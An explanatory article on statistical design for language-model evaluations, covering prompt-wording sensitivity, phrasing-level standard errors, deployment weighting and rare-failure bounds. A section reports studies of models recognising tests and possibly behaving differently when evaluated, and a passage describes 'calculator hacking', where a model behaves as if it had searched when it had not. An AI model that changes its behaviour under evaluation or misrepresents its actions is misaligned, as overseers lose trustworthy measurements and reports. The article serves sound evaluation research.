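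The disagreement is therefore mostly about which conditions experimenters can safely ignore. When they study people, they can draw on long experience of which conditions make no difference. Ball and colleagues argue that this experience is a poor guide to language models.

### GPT-4 and the mangoes

Ball and colleagues' evidence comes from simple tasks they gave GPT-4, a leading model at the time. In one task, the model received a list that repeated two words, such as "mango" and "peach", in random order, and had to count how often one of them appeared. The original prompt put the question before the list, and the reworded prompt put it after. The researchers ran each condition 500 times, with a new random list each time.

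| List length | Original prompt | Reworded prompt | Original prompt, "airedale" and "aspidistra" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.0% | 96.6% | 91.2% |
| 15 | 61.2% | 88.6% | 53.6% |
| 20 | 48.2% | 76.2% | 29.6% |
| 30 | 12.4% | 43.6% | 7.4% |
| 40 | 12.6% | 21.0% | 7.6% |

For lists of 20 words, the rewording raised accuracy from 48.2% to 76.2%. By the usual formula, the 48.2% figure has a margin of error of 4.4 points. That margin covers random variation in the lists and the model's replies, but not the choice of wording. An evaluator who had used only the original prompt would have concluded that GPT-4 counts 20-word lists correctly between 44% and 53% of the time.

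The experiment doesn't show which part of the rewording mattered. Ball and colleagues describe the new position of the list as the main change, so the effect may have little to do with the words themselves. The rewording also didn't help every model equally. GPT-3.5 improved from 17.8% to 33.0% on lists of 20 words but fell from 61.8% to 55.6% on lists of 15, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

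Testing a single rewording can disprove the assumption that wording makes no difference, but it can't show how much rewordings usually matter. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the problem may be larger, smaller or negligible on other tasks, and argue that anyone who wants to ignore it should first show that it is negligible.

### Re-examining GSM-Symbolic

Claims that a model is fragile can rest on the same mistake as claims that it is capable. Mirzadeh and colleagues built the benchmark GSM-Symbolic by turning 100 primary-school mathematics questions from an older benchmark, GSM8K, into templates and generating 50 variants from each with different names and numbers. They reported that 25 models generally did worse on the variants than on the originals, and concluded that the models were not genuinely reasoning.

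Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test with 20 of the open-weight models, which have 2 to 27 billion parameters. They analysed the answers with a mixed model:

log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁·variant + u_question

Here "variant" is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version, and u_question is the random effect of the question. They estimated the uncertainty in β₁ by drawing 100 questions at random with replacement, each with all of its variants, refitting the model, and repeating this 2,000 times. Resampling whole questions matters because results for the 50 variants of a question are not independent.

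Eight of the 20 models did significantly worse on the variants when tested individually:

| Model | Original questions | Variants | Still significant after allowing for larger numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | Yes |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 36.0% | 27.5% | No |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 31.0% | 22.8% | No |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.0% | 61.1% | Yes |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 87.0% | 79.4% | No |
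| Llama 3 8B | 55.0% | 47.4% | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | 19.0% | 12.0% | No |
| Mathstral 7B | 82.0% | 75.1% | Yes |

After a correction for testing 20 models, only Phi-2's drop remained significant. The last column concerns a flaw in the benchmark, which is that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range did not increase significantly. When Długosz and colleagues added a term for the size of the numbers in each question, the drop remained significant for four of the eight models before the correction and only for Phi-2 after it.

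The benchmark therefore defeats the purpose of the invariance requirement, since multiplying larger numbers is harder even for a model that reasons perfectly well. Phi-2's results fit this explanation. When asked to write a short Python program, which a computer then ran, Phi-2 solved 63.0% of the originals and 66.6% of the variants. The model could still set up the calculation when the names and numbers changed, but apparently struggled to carry it out itself.

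This re-examination does not support the claim that the drop reveals a general lack of reasoning. The evidence that accuracy tends to be lower on the variants is stronger than the count of eight suggests. Accuracy fell for 19 of the 20 models, and the average change across all 20 was a drop of 5.3 points. The 19 drops are not independent confirmations, because every model answered the same 100 originals. Still, the lack of a significant result for a model is not evidence that its accuracy held steady. Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3, for example, lost 6.7 points, and the 95% interval for the change in its odds of a correct answer runs from a two-thirds reduction to a slight increase.

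The statistical model has a random term for questions but not for prompt wording, so its results can extend to similar questions but not to other prompt formats. The format seems to matter. Długosz and colleagues tested the eight models with four other formats, and for five of the models the drop was not significant in any of those formats.

### The standard error for unseen phrasings

How much less certain is a warning rate if it has to hold for phrasings that nobody tested? Suppose that an experimenter draws P phrasings at random from all the ways in which users might ask the question and runs each one n times. The score of run j with phrasing i is

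y_ij = μ + v_i + e_ij

where μ is the average warning rate over all phrasings, v_i is how far phrasing i lies from that average, and e_ij is the random variation between replies. The average of n runs of one phrasing has a variance of σ²_v + σ²_w/n, where σ²_v is the variance between phrasings and σ²_w is the variance within a phrasing. Averaging over P independent phrasings divides this by P, so the standard error of the overall average is

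SE = √(σ²_v/P + σ²_w/(P·n))

More runs reduce only the second term. Take σ²_v = 0.01 and σ²_w = 0.20, which is what a warning rate of 70% implies if the rates for individual phrasings have a standard deviation of 10 points. With 2,000 runs in total, the second term is always 0.0001, and the first depends on the number of phrasings:

| Phrasings | Runs of each | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
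| 4 | 500 | 0.051 | ± 0.16 |
| 40 | 50 | 0.019 | ± 0.04 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.010 | ± 0.02 |

An analyst who treats the four phrasings as fixed drops the first term and gets a standard error of 0.010, a fifth of the correct figure. The interval is even further off, because estimating the phrasing variance from only four averages raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 3.18. The company would report a warning rate between 68% and 72%, but its data only support a range of 54% to 86%.

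The counting experiment is an extreme case because it tested only two prompts. GPT-4's accuracy on 20-word lists averaged 62.2% across them. The t multiplier for a 95% interval is then 12.7, so the interval for the average over all possible wordings extends about 178 points on either side and covers every accuracy from 0 to 100%. A thousand runs were plenty for comparing the two prompts, but two prompts were too few to estimate the average for other wordings.

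These intervals are for the average over phrasings, but a user sends one phrasing, and its rate can be far from the average. To predict the rate for a single untested phrasing, the analyst has to add σ²_v to the squared standard error. This gives an interval of about ± 0.36 with four phrasings and ± 0.21 with 40. Testing more than 40 hardly narrows the interval, because the remaining spread comes from real differences between phrasings. Only making the assistant less sensitive to wording can reduce those differences.

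If extra phrasings cost nothing, the best plan is to use each one once. But if a person has to write and check them, repeating each phrasing makes sense. Where a new phrasing costs c times as much as a run, the most precise average for a given budget comes from

n = √(c·σ²_w/σ²_v)

With the variances above, n is about 45 if adding a phrasing takes the same resources as 100 runs. So 40 phrasings with 50 runs each would be close to the best plan.

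As with base items, a comparison between the two system prompts is more precise if both are tested with the same phrasings. Suppose the gap between the prompts varies across phrasings with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With four phrasings, each run 500 times under each prompt, the standard error of the gap is 2.9 points. If each prompt had its own four phrasings, it would be 7.2 points.

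### When the tested phrasings are the right ones

Treating phrasings as fixed is correct if the tested ones are the only ones that matter. For example, a cleaning-products app might let users choose from four preset questions instead of typing their own. Those four phrasings are then the whole population, and 0.010 is the right standard error. If the app has ten preset questions and the company tests four at random, the phrasing term is multiplied by 1 − 4/10, and the standard error is about 0.040.

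Fixed levels are also right when the conclusion is about one named contrast. A developer deciding whether a program should place a list before or after the question needs to compare those two prompts, and a random sample of other wordings would not help. The blog post *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, on R-bloggers, notes that in psychology, too, treating stimuli as fixed is "not always an error" and that the correct approach is debatable in some situations.

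When it is debatable which standard error to use, the choice can depend on how the conclusion is worded. The small standard error is enough for "the assistant gave the warning in 70% of replies to these four questions", but "the assistant gives the warning 70% of the time" requires the large one. Companies and researchers usually want to make the second claim.

### Drawing new settings for every question

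Sampling phrasings at random is the direct remedy, and Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-level Randomization*, propose an efficient way to do it for a whole benchmark. An evaluator usually chooses one prompt template and uses it for every question. If the template happens to suit the model, it raises the score on many questions at once, and these errors do not cancel out. Suppose that a benchmark has m questions, that each score has a variance of s² and that any two scores have a correlation of ρ because they share a template. The variance of the average score is then

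(s²/m)·[1 + (m − 1)·ρ]

With 100 questions and s² = 0.20, the standard deviation is 4.5 points if ρ is zero and 7.7 points if ρ is 0.02. Even a weak correlation matters because it adds up over the 4,950 pairs that 100 questions form.

Instance-level randomisation draws a new setting for every question, so a template that helps the model on one question is offset by one that hurts it on another. In the earlier table's terms, this moves an evaluation from a few phrasings with many runs each towards many phrasings with one run each. Li, Wu and colleagues varied the worked examples in the prompt, the task description, the format and the labels of the answer options. They needed about three runs through the benchmark to bring the standard deviation of the average score down to 2 points, compared with about 6.5 for the older method, which changes the setting only between runs. Part of this reduction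 came from varying several factors, since the older method varied only one.

They also showed why a single template can be unfair to some models. Across different sets of worked examples, the scores of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 72B had a moderately strong negative correlation, so examples that helped one tended to hurt the other. For GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, they compared eight sets of examples on three benchmarks and found gaps of up to 12 points between the best and worst sets. They report that all these gaps were statistically significant, but their test didn't correct for having picked the two most extreme of eight runs, which exaggerates the significance.

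The method estimates the average better but is worse at identifying which phrasings make the model omit the warning. A company that wants to know this still has to repeat some of the phrasings.

### A quarter of a billion answers, thirteen phrasings

*DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues) took the opposite approach and ran nearly every combination of five prompt factors on 100 questions from each of 78 datasets. The factors were instruction phrasing (13 versions), option labels (6), the separator between options (7), option order (6) and the number of worked examples (zero or five), which together give 6,552 versions of each question. The collection contains more than 250 million predictions from five models of at most eight billion parameters, and anyone can download it.

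The collection is large enough to check how well results for some combinations predict results for others. Habba and colleagues simulated an experimenter who sees only a sample of the prompts and wants to find a good one. Choosing the best level of each factor separately worked better than choosing the best complete prompt in the sample, so the average effect of a level was a useful guide to combinations the experimenter had not seen.

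The collection is a much weaker guide to untested phrasings, because it has only 13 phrasings, however many predictions it contains. Habba and colleagues wrote these themselves, partly following existing benchmarks. Even if they knew the effect of each one exactly, the variance between phrasings in general could be anywhere from half to 2.7 times their estimate. The phrasings also vary only the instruction around a multiple-choice question, not the wording of the question itself.

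In *DOVE*, OLMo's accuracy on the sentence-completion benchmark HellaSwag ranged from 1% to 99% depending on the prompt. Random guessing would give 25%, so wording alone is unlikely to explain the 1%. The prompts also varied the order of the answer options, and one order always puts the correct option first. A model that nearly always picks the option in the same position would score close to 100% under some orders and close to zero under others. The phrasings changed the accuracy of Mistral's model by 8 points when averaged over the other factors, which is a more realistic measure of the effect of wording.

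### Whose phrasings are they?

The standard error formula assumes that the phrasings are a random sample from the population the conclusion is about. Li, Wu and colleagues define a model's true score as its average over the joint distribution of all the settings that might affect it, and note that different users choose different settings. But an evaluator can only sample from an existing pool of phrasings. Sampling at random avoids relying on one arbitrarily chosen template, but it can't correct for a pool that differs from what users write.

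The same is true if a language model writes the paraphrases. A company could ask a model for 2,000 versions of the bleach question and run each once. The standard error of 0.010 would then be correct for the average over everything the model would write in response to that request. But users might write shorter questions with more spelling mistakes, mention the bleach only in passing or not ask about safety at all. If the warning rate were 70% for the generated phrasings and 60% for the users' own, the company would report 70%, plus or minus 2 points. Generating more paraphrases would narrow that margin without bringing the estimate closer to 60%.

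Generated phrasings may also be less varied than their number suggests. If the company gives the generator four styles to imitate and asks for ten paraphrases in each, the 40 paraphrases can be closer to four independent phrasings than to 40. Adding a second and third generator helps show whether the experiment's result depends on the generator, but three generators are a very small sample, and all of them may write more neatly than people do.

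A company can test for this problem by asking people to write some of the phrasings. It can describe a situation, such as a dirty bathroom and a cupboard with bleach and vinegar in it, and ask what they would type. They should not see an existing version of the question, because they would probably borrow its words. With 40 phrasings from people, 40 from the generator and 50 runs of each, the difference between the two average warning rates has a standard error of about 0.026, given the same variances as before. A gap of 10 percentage points would be nearly four standard errors, so the company would be unlikely to miss it. The company still needs a sample of real conversations to learn how users word the question, because the volunteers are only imagining the situation.

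## Can a fixed factorial design estimate behaviour in open-ended deployment?

A factorial experiment measures the warning rate in each of its cells, but a company usually wants to know how often its own users will get the warning. That also depends on how often each cell occurs in real use. The *deployment distribution* is the inputs and contexts that a released model actually meets, with their frequencies. If w_c is the share of real questions that fall into cell c, and μ_c is the warning rate there, the company's target is the weighted average

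θ = Σ w_c·μ_c

A balanced grid has the same number of runs in every cell, so its plain average gives every cell the same weight. With eight noise settings, each counts for an eighth of the average, whether it applies to most users or hardly any.

### How the weights can reverse a ranking

In the invented comparison of two system prompts, B had the higher average, 72% against 68%. Half of the questions in that test were in Swahili. Suppose that only 5% of the company's real questions are, while wording and conversation length stay evenly split. Prompt A gives the warning in 86% of English runs and 50% of Swahili runs, and B in 74% and 70%. The averages are then

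- A: 0.95 × 0.86 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.842
- B: 0.95 × 0.74 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.738

A is now ahead by more than ten points, although no reply in the experiment has changed. If s is the share of questions in Swahili, B's advantage over A is 0.32s − 0.12, which is zero at s = 37.5%. The company therefore only needs to know whether the share is above or below 37.5%.

The shares of colloquial questions and late turns can't change the ranking in this example, because they affect both prompts equally. Only a noise factor that interacts with the system prompt could change it.

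The weights also change the transmitted variance. With 5% Swahili, A's standard deviation falls from 0.194 to 0.107, while B's only falls from 0.075 to 0.073. B is still the more even prompt, but by much less than in the balanced grid. The overall average also doesn't show that Swahili speakers get the warning only half of the time under A. If the company can detect the language reliably, it can give each group the better prompt, A for English and B for Swahili, which raises the average to 85.2%.

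Giving every condition equal weight is a common default. *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies* (2026), which covers factorial comparisons of language models, allows a uniform distribution over a factor's levels when the experimenter has no prior knowledge. Benchmarks also tend to weight their tasks roughly equally. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) notes that an average over the subjects of an exam such as MMLU ignores how often users ask about each subject, and recommends reweighting by that frequency in deployment where possible.

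Political scientists have the same problem with conjoint experiments, in which people choose between invented profiles with randomly varied attributes. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, found that 88% of the articles they reviewed gave all levels of each attribute equal probability. They re-examined a survey in which being a woman seemed to make no difference to support for a candidate for the US Congress (−0.09 percentage points). When they gave the candidates' other attributes the frequencies found among real Republican politicians, the effect was −1.98 points. It was +5.69 points with the frequencies found among Democrats. For presidential candidates, using real frequencies made little difference because gender hardly interacted with the other attributes.

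The two reweighted figures are less certain than they look, because they come from simulated experiments that treated a model fitted to the survey as the truth. When de la Cuesta and colleagues analysed the survey's actual answers for both offices together, they estimated −2.87 points for Republicans (−6.39 to +0.63) and +2.84 for Democrats (−0.20 to +5.87), so neither was clearly different from zero.

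### Reweighting a finished experiment

An analyst can apply new weights without running the experiment again. The estimate is the sum of w_c·p̂_c, where p̂_c is the observed warning rate in cell c. The cost is precision. A standard measure of this cost is the effective sample size,

ESS = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

where w_i is the weight of run i. With 20 runs in each of eight cells, prompt A has 160 runs, but half of them are in Swahili and now count for only 5% of the average. The effective sample size is about 88. Those Swahili runs are still useful for finding out how well the assistant serves Swahili speakers.

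*Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) sets the weights for its combined score by hand, giving 40% to one mathematics benchmark, 30% to another, 20% to science questions and 10% to a test of truthfulness. It presents this score as an illustration and reports how the scores change under other weights. Weights chosen this way reflect priorities rather than observed frequencies, so the weighted score does not predict what users will experience.

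Knowing the exact frequency of each cell is not enough if the questions in a cell differ from the ones real users ask. *Estimation and Inference on Treatment Effects Under Treatment-Based Sampling* (2017) states the requirement formally for economics. The experiment and the target population may contain the conditions in different proportions, but the distribution of outcomes under given conditions must be the same in both. Suppose the cell for colloquial Swahili contains translated questions about cleaning bathrooms, while real users in that cell mostly ask about disinfecting drinking water with bleach. The 68% that the experiment found for prompt B in early turns may then be wrong for those users, and multiplying it by the cell's true share doesn't correct the error.

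The grid also has to include every condition that occurs in deployment. The deployment-weighted scores in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) require this because they weight each test result by its condition's frequency in deployment divided by that condition's frequency in the test. If the test has no Arabic questions, the weight for Arabic is undefined because the denominator is zero.

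### Conditions that occur together

A factorial design makes its factors independent. For example, formal and colloquial questions are equally common in each language, so the analyst can separate the effect of wording from that of language. Deployment conditions, such as language and topic, are often correlated. People in one country may use an assistant mainly for homework and people in another mainly for work. Some factor levels also exist in only one language. Sheng, a Nairobi slang that mixes Swahili and English, has no English counterpart, so an experimenter can't cross it with language.

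The correlation can change the average even when the share of each level stays the same. In the first bleach example, the warning rates were 95% for formal English, 70% for colloquial English, 85% for formal Portuguese and 30% for colloquial Portuguese. Suppose that half of the questions are in Portuguese and half are colloquial:

| How wording and language go together | Average warning rate |
|---|---|
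| Half of the questions in each language are colloquial | 70% |
| 90% of Portuguese and 10% of English questions are colloquial | 64% |
| 10% of Portuguese and 90% of English questions are colloquial | 76% |

A company that knew only the overall shares of Portuguese and slang could not tell these cases apart. It would need the joint frequencies, meaning the share of questions in each combination.

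In the bleach case, the company needs less information to compare two system prompts than to predict the warning rate of either one. De la Cuesta and colleagues show that separate frequencies for each attribute are enough to estimate the effect of another attribute, here the system prompt, as long as there are no interactions among three or more attributes. The company would need the joint frequencies of slang and Portuguese if, for example, one prompt did worse on colloquial Portuguese than its separate problems with slang and with Portuguese would explain.

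### Conditions outside the grid

Users also do things that no cell represents. They upload a photograph of two bottles, dictate a question while the tap is running, or paste in a recipe for home-made cleaner. Let q be the share of real use outside the grid and m the correctly weighted warning rate inside it. If nobody knows anything about the rest, the assistant might give the warning there never or always, so the overall rate lies between

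(1 − q)·m and (1 − q)·m + q

With q = 0.2 and m = 0.9, the range is 0.72 to 0.92. Its width is always q, so a million more runs inside the grid would measure m almost perfectly but still leave the range 20 percentage points wide.

The same reasoning applies to comparisons between prompts. With 5% Swahili, prompt A leads prompt B by 10.4 points. If a fifth of real use lies outside the grid, the overall result could be anything from a 28-point lead for A to a 12-point lead for B. A is certain to lead overall only if q, the share of use outside the grid, is less than 0.104/1.104, or about 9%.

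The company can narrow the range by testing some of the missing conditions, which reduces q, or by making an assumption about the untested ones. If it assumes that the warning rate outside the grid is between 60% and 95%, the range in the first example narrows to 84–91%. The company should report that assumption with the range, which depends on it. It also has to estimate q, which requires looking at real conversations.

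### Users and models change

Both the weights and the warning rates can change after the test. If the share of Swahili questions rises from 5% to 40% because the company starts advertising in Tanzania, A's average falls from 84.2% to 71.6%, and B, at 72.4%, becomes slightly better. The company can calculate this from the old results. But an update to the model can change the warning rates in the cells, and then the company has to run the experiment again.

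OpenAI has measured such changes in real traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT across four model releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For the typical category, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, but for the categories that varied most, the change between models was larger. Some of the variation within a deployment came from updates to the system prompt rather than from changes in what users asked.

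### A model may recognise the test

A grid of matched questions also looks like a test. If a model recognises it as one and behaves differently, the measured rates won't apply to real use, even with the right weights.

In Williams and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.2 read complete transcripts and judged whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from every group of conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. Its reasoning relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Some of the misclassified ChatGPT conversations were understandable mistakes, since the users were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments.

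*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), from LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, evaluated twelve models on a similar task, using 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. The newest model scored highest in each of the three closed-model families.

These results show that models can recognise many tests when asked, but not how often they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. Williams and colleagues found unprompted reasoning about being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of transcripts from alignment tests, but in only 0.018% of real conversations. *EvalDetectBench* also cites experiments in which strengthening or removing the internal activations associated with awareness of being tested changed models' safety-related behaviour. A model that recognises a test could therefore realistically behave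 differently, but the size of the difference in any particular test is unknown.

If recognising a test raised the assistant's warning rate equally in every cell, comparisons between cells would still be valid. But if the assistant recognises the test more often in some cells than in others, the experiment can show an effect that doesn't exist in real use. In an invented example, the assistant gives the warning in 95% of runs when it recognises a test and in 70% when it doesn't, regardless of wording. If it recognises 80% of the formal questions but only 20% of the colloquial ones, the measured rates are 90% and 75%. The experimenter would report that slang lowers the warning rate by 15 points, when slang only made the test harder to recognise.

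Making tests look realistic is difficult. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) rewrote test prompts to resemble real use, which raised the share classified as deployment-like from 14.8% to 26.4%. Random rewriting had almost no effect (15.1%), so the targeted changes helped, but nearly three quarters of the prompts still looked like tests. The task itself can also suggest a test. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many of the risks it tests for occur only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform, so a well-informed model could reasonably suspect a test even in a realistic setting. Even an ordinary question, such as one about bleach, would raise suspicion if the model received forty matched versions of it in one conversation.

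### What a grid can show that observed traffic cannot

A good reply to these objections is that observed traffic often can't reveal causes. Suppose a company uses prompt A, and its English-speaking users all write formally while its Swahili-speaking users all write colloquially. With early and late turns equally common, the warning rate is 92% in English and 44% in Swahili. Wording and language are completely aliased, so no amount of this traffic can show how much of the 48-point gap each one causes. The factorial experiment also includes formal Swahili and colloquial English, so its results can separate the two effects, which are 36 points for language and 12 for wording. The company then knows to work on Swahili first.

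A cell can help explain why the assistant fails even if it has zero weight in the deployment average. Formal Swahili, for example, is useful in this experiment although nobody in the company's traffic writes it. Results for separate cells also remain useful when the mix of users changes, while an average over last month's traffic describes only that month's mix.

A factor's effect in an experiment may differ from its effect in real life. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024) finds that experiments with many attributes can exaggerate effects and even reverse their direction. It studied people, whose attention shifts when an experimenter lists attributes side by side. Language models may not share that weakness, but detecting a test could distort their results in a similar way.

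### Brunswik's representative design

In the 1940s and 1950s, the psychologist Egon Brunswik argued against relying on factorial experiments. Psychologists sampled people carefully, he said, but then put them in situations that an experimenter had invented. In a *representative design*, the experimenter samples situations from the person's normal surroundings and keeps the correlations that occur naturally in them. For an experiment on judging size published in 1944, Brunswik had someone interrupt a student at irregular moments of daily life and ask for the size of whatever the student was looking at.

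Those correlations matter because people use them. *User Willingness-aware Sales Talk Dataset* (2024) explains that Brunswik used "ecological validity" to mean the correlation between a cue and what it indicates. Many researchers now use the term for how well an experiment's results apply to everyday life. A language model may use such cues too. If teenagers write more slang than adults, a model might treat slang as a sign of a young user and give more safety advice. A grid that pairs slang equally often with signs of youth and of age removes the correlation that made slang informative.

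For a language model, the simplest representative design is a random sample of real conversations. It weights combinations of conditions by how often they occur in deployment, including combinations that nobody thought of. However, language and wording are as correlated in the sample as they are among users, so their effects are hard to separate.

### Varying factors within real conversations

A hybrid design takes the situations from real use and the comparisons from factorial experiments. For the bleach case, it could work like this:

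1. Draw conversations about cleaning products at random from the company's traffic, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Generate the next reply under both system prompts, several times each.
3. For selected conversations, also change one or two noise factors, such as the wording of the last message, wherever the correct answer stays the same.
4. Compare the warning rates within each conversation, and average the differences over the sample.

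Differences in difficulty cancel out, as they do with shared base items. De la Cuesta and colleagues describe a version of this plan for surveys, which they call *mixed randomization*. It gives each level of the main factor equal probability and draws the other attributes from their real joint distribution. Li, Sanchez and colleagues did something similar when they rewrote real patients' questions in neutral prose.

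The company can also sample some groups more heavily. In a random sample of 600 conversations, only about 30 would be in Swahili. With one reply to each under prompt A, the standard error of the Swahili warning rate would be about 9 points. Sampling 300 conversations in each language reduces it to about 3 points. Weighting the languages back to 95% and 5% then gives an overall rate with a standard error of 1.9 points instead of 1.5, a small loss of precision compared with the gain for Swahili.

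Changing real conversations can make them unrealistic. A question about an Ohio tax return is still clear when translated into Swahili, but hardly anyone would ask it in Swahili. The measured effect of translation therefore reflects how the model would respond to English speakers' questions in Swahili, which may differ from how it responds to Swahili speakers' own questions.

### OpenAI's simulated deployments

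Williams and colleagues used a simple form of the hybrid in which the only factor was the model. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They used an automated grader to measure the rate of misbehaviour in these replies, which served as a forecast for the new model after release. They checked the forecasts by applying the same grader to the new model's real conversations. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments.

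The baseline was a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where the real rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 12 times and the difficult prompts did so 7 times. Three of the baseline's six misses were ties, because neither model had produced any extremist content in response to those prompts. The simulation's advantage is therefore partly due to the baseline's lack of sensitivity to differences in extremist content.

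The forecasts did less well against a simpler baseline, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Williams and colleagues had predicted in advance that the simulation would beat this baseline for GPT-5.4, but the data did not support that prediction (p = 0.66). Many rates had hardly changed, which favours the baseline. Among the eleven categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation was closer than the baseline in eight.

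The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies to its own real conversations. The model and conversations were the same as in deployment, so any remaining difference came from the test environment. This difference accounted for most of the largest errors. If the environment had matched exactly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Testing on real conversations is therefore not enough if the tools and other software around the model behave differently in the test.

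Agents that edit files and use online services are harder to simulate, because their results depend on systems that the experimenter can't safely let an unreleased model change. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's employees. At first, a model asked to pick the real session from a pair mistook the imitation for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model had access to the original session, the matching code, past tool responses and read-only network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing.

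The simulated conversations looked much more like real use than conventional tests did. All three of the study's measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real traffic. But *EvalDetectBench* found that real conversations carry traces of the model that took part in them. In a crossed experiment with six models as writers and the same six as judges, the writer's identity explained 11.25% of the variance in how test-like a conversation seemed. Regenerating up to nine of the last messages did not remove the effect. A new model that continues an older model's conversation therefore still has traces of the older model in its context, although no one has shown that this changes its behaviour.

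### Who can sample real conversations

A sample of real use represents only the conversations that the experimenter is allowed to use. Williams and colleagues included only users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files. People who turn off data sharing may ask more sensitive questions, and companies that use the API write their own system prompts. All of this excluded traffic is part of q, the share outside the experiment, and a larger sample of the remaining conversations would not show how the model behaves there.

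Researchers outside the company usually can't access its conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute. WildChat is a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. They still correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of cases, which is better than chance. WildChat may work less well for other companies' models because all its conversations were with OpenAI's.

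*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report published in March 2026, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It collects experts' views and does not measure how common each problem is, but several of those views bear on the weights in the deployment average. Detailed logs can expose users' private information even when they omit names, while summaries that protect privacy lose detail. A summary might give the share of questions in Swahili and the share about cleaning products, but not the share that are both.

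Rao and colleagues also report that those who need information about how a model is used often don't have it. The laboratory that trained a model may not know how people use it unless the companies that deploy it monitor that use and share what they find. Those companies may have promised their customers not to share this information, or may need each user's consent. The laboratory has the most reason to test many system prompts and kinds of users, but it may not know how common each is in traffic that comes through those companies, which it would need to know to weight the results.

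## What can a designed experiment say about rare failures?

A factorial experiment can efficiently measure how often the assistant gives the chlorine warning on average and how much that rate varies between conditions, but it can still miss the assistant's worst or rarest behaviour. Even a company that could sample its own traffic freely would probably never see a failure that happens once in a million conversations.

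Suppose the assistant omits the warning in 1 of 1,000 replies under one system prompt and in 1 of 100,000 under another. With 1,600 runs of each prompt, there is a 20% chance that even the first will produce no omissions. Yet in 10 million uses, the first prompt would lead to 10,000 omissions and the second to 100.

An efficient design saves runs by testing only a few levels of each factor and often by ignoring interactions among three or more factors. It can therefore miss a rare failure that depends on an unusual level or on one of those interactions. Testers can use covering arrays to search systematically for bad combinations, but only among the levels they have listed.

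### When no run fails

If each run fails independently with probability p, the probability that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*, which medical researchers use when no patient in a trial had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. With 20 runs, the rule gives 15%, while the exact bound is 13.9%.

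Sixteen cells with 100 runs each make 1,600 runs. If none fails, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 3/1,600, or 0.19%, which allows up to 18,750 failures in 10 million uses, though the true number could be zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that drug-safety staff who use the rule to assign frequencies can make unobserved side effects look more common than they are.

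The figure of 18,750 is also valid only if test inputs are drawn the same way as deployment inputs, and those in a balanced grid are not. Each cell has only 100 runs, so its own bound is 3%. If half of all real conversations fall into one cell, and the assistant fails in 3% of them and nowhere else, the company will see 150,000 failures in 10 million uses. The experiment would still have had about a 5% chance of finding none.

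Repeated questions weaken the bound too. If the 100 runs in each cell are two runs of each of 50 questions, the experiment has sampled only 50 questions. By the rule of three, the model could fail every time on up to 6% of similar questions.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also asks how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. For a language model, the equivalent question is what fraction of failures the judge recognises. If the judge catches only half of the omissions, the bound doubles to 0.38%.

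### Conditions that almost never occur

Suppose that dictation software sometimes turns "bleach" into "beach", and that the assistant then never gives the warning. If this happens in 1 of 10,000 conversations, it causes 1,000 failures in 10 million. The probability that n random conversations include at least one such case is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

This reaches 95% at about 30,000 conversations. With 1,600 conversations, it is only 15%.

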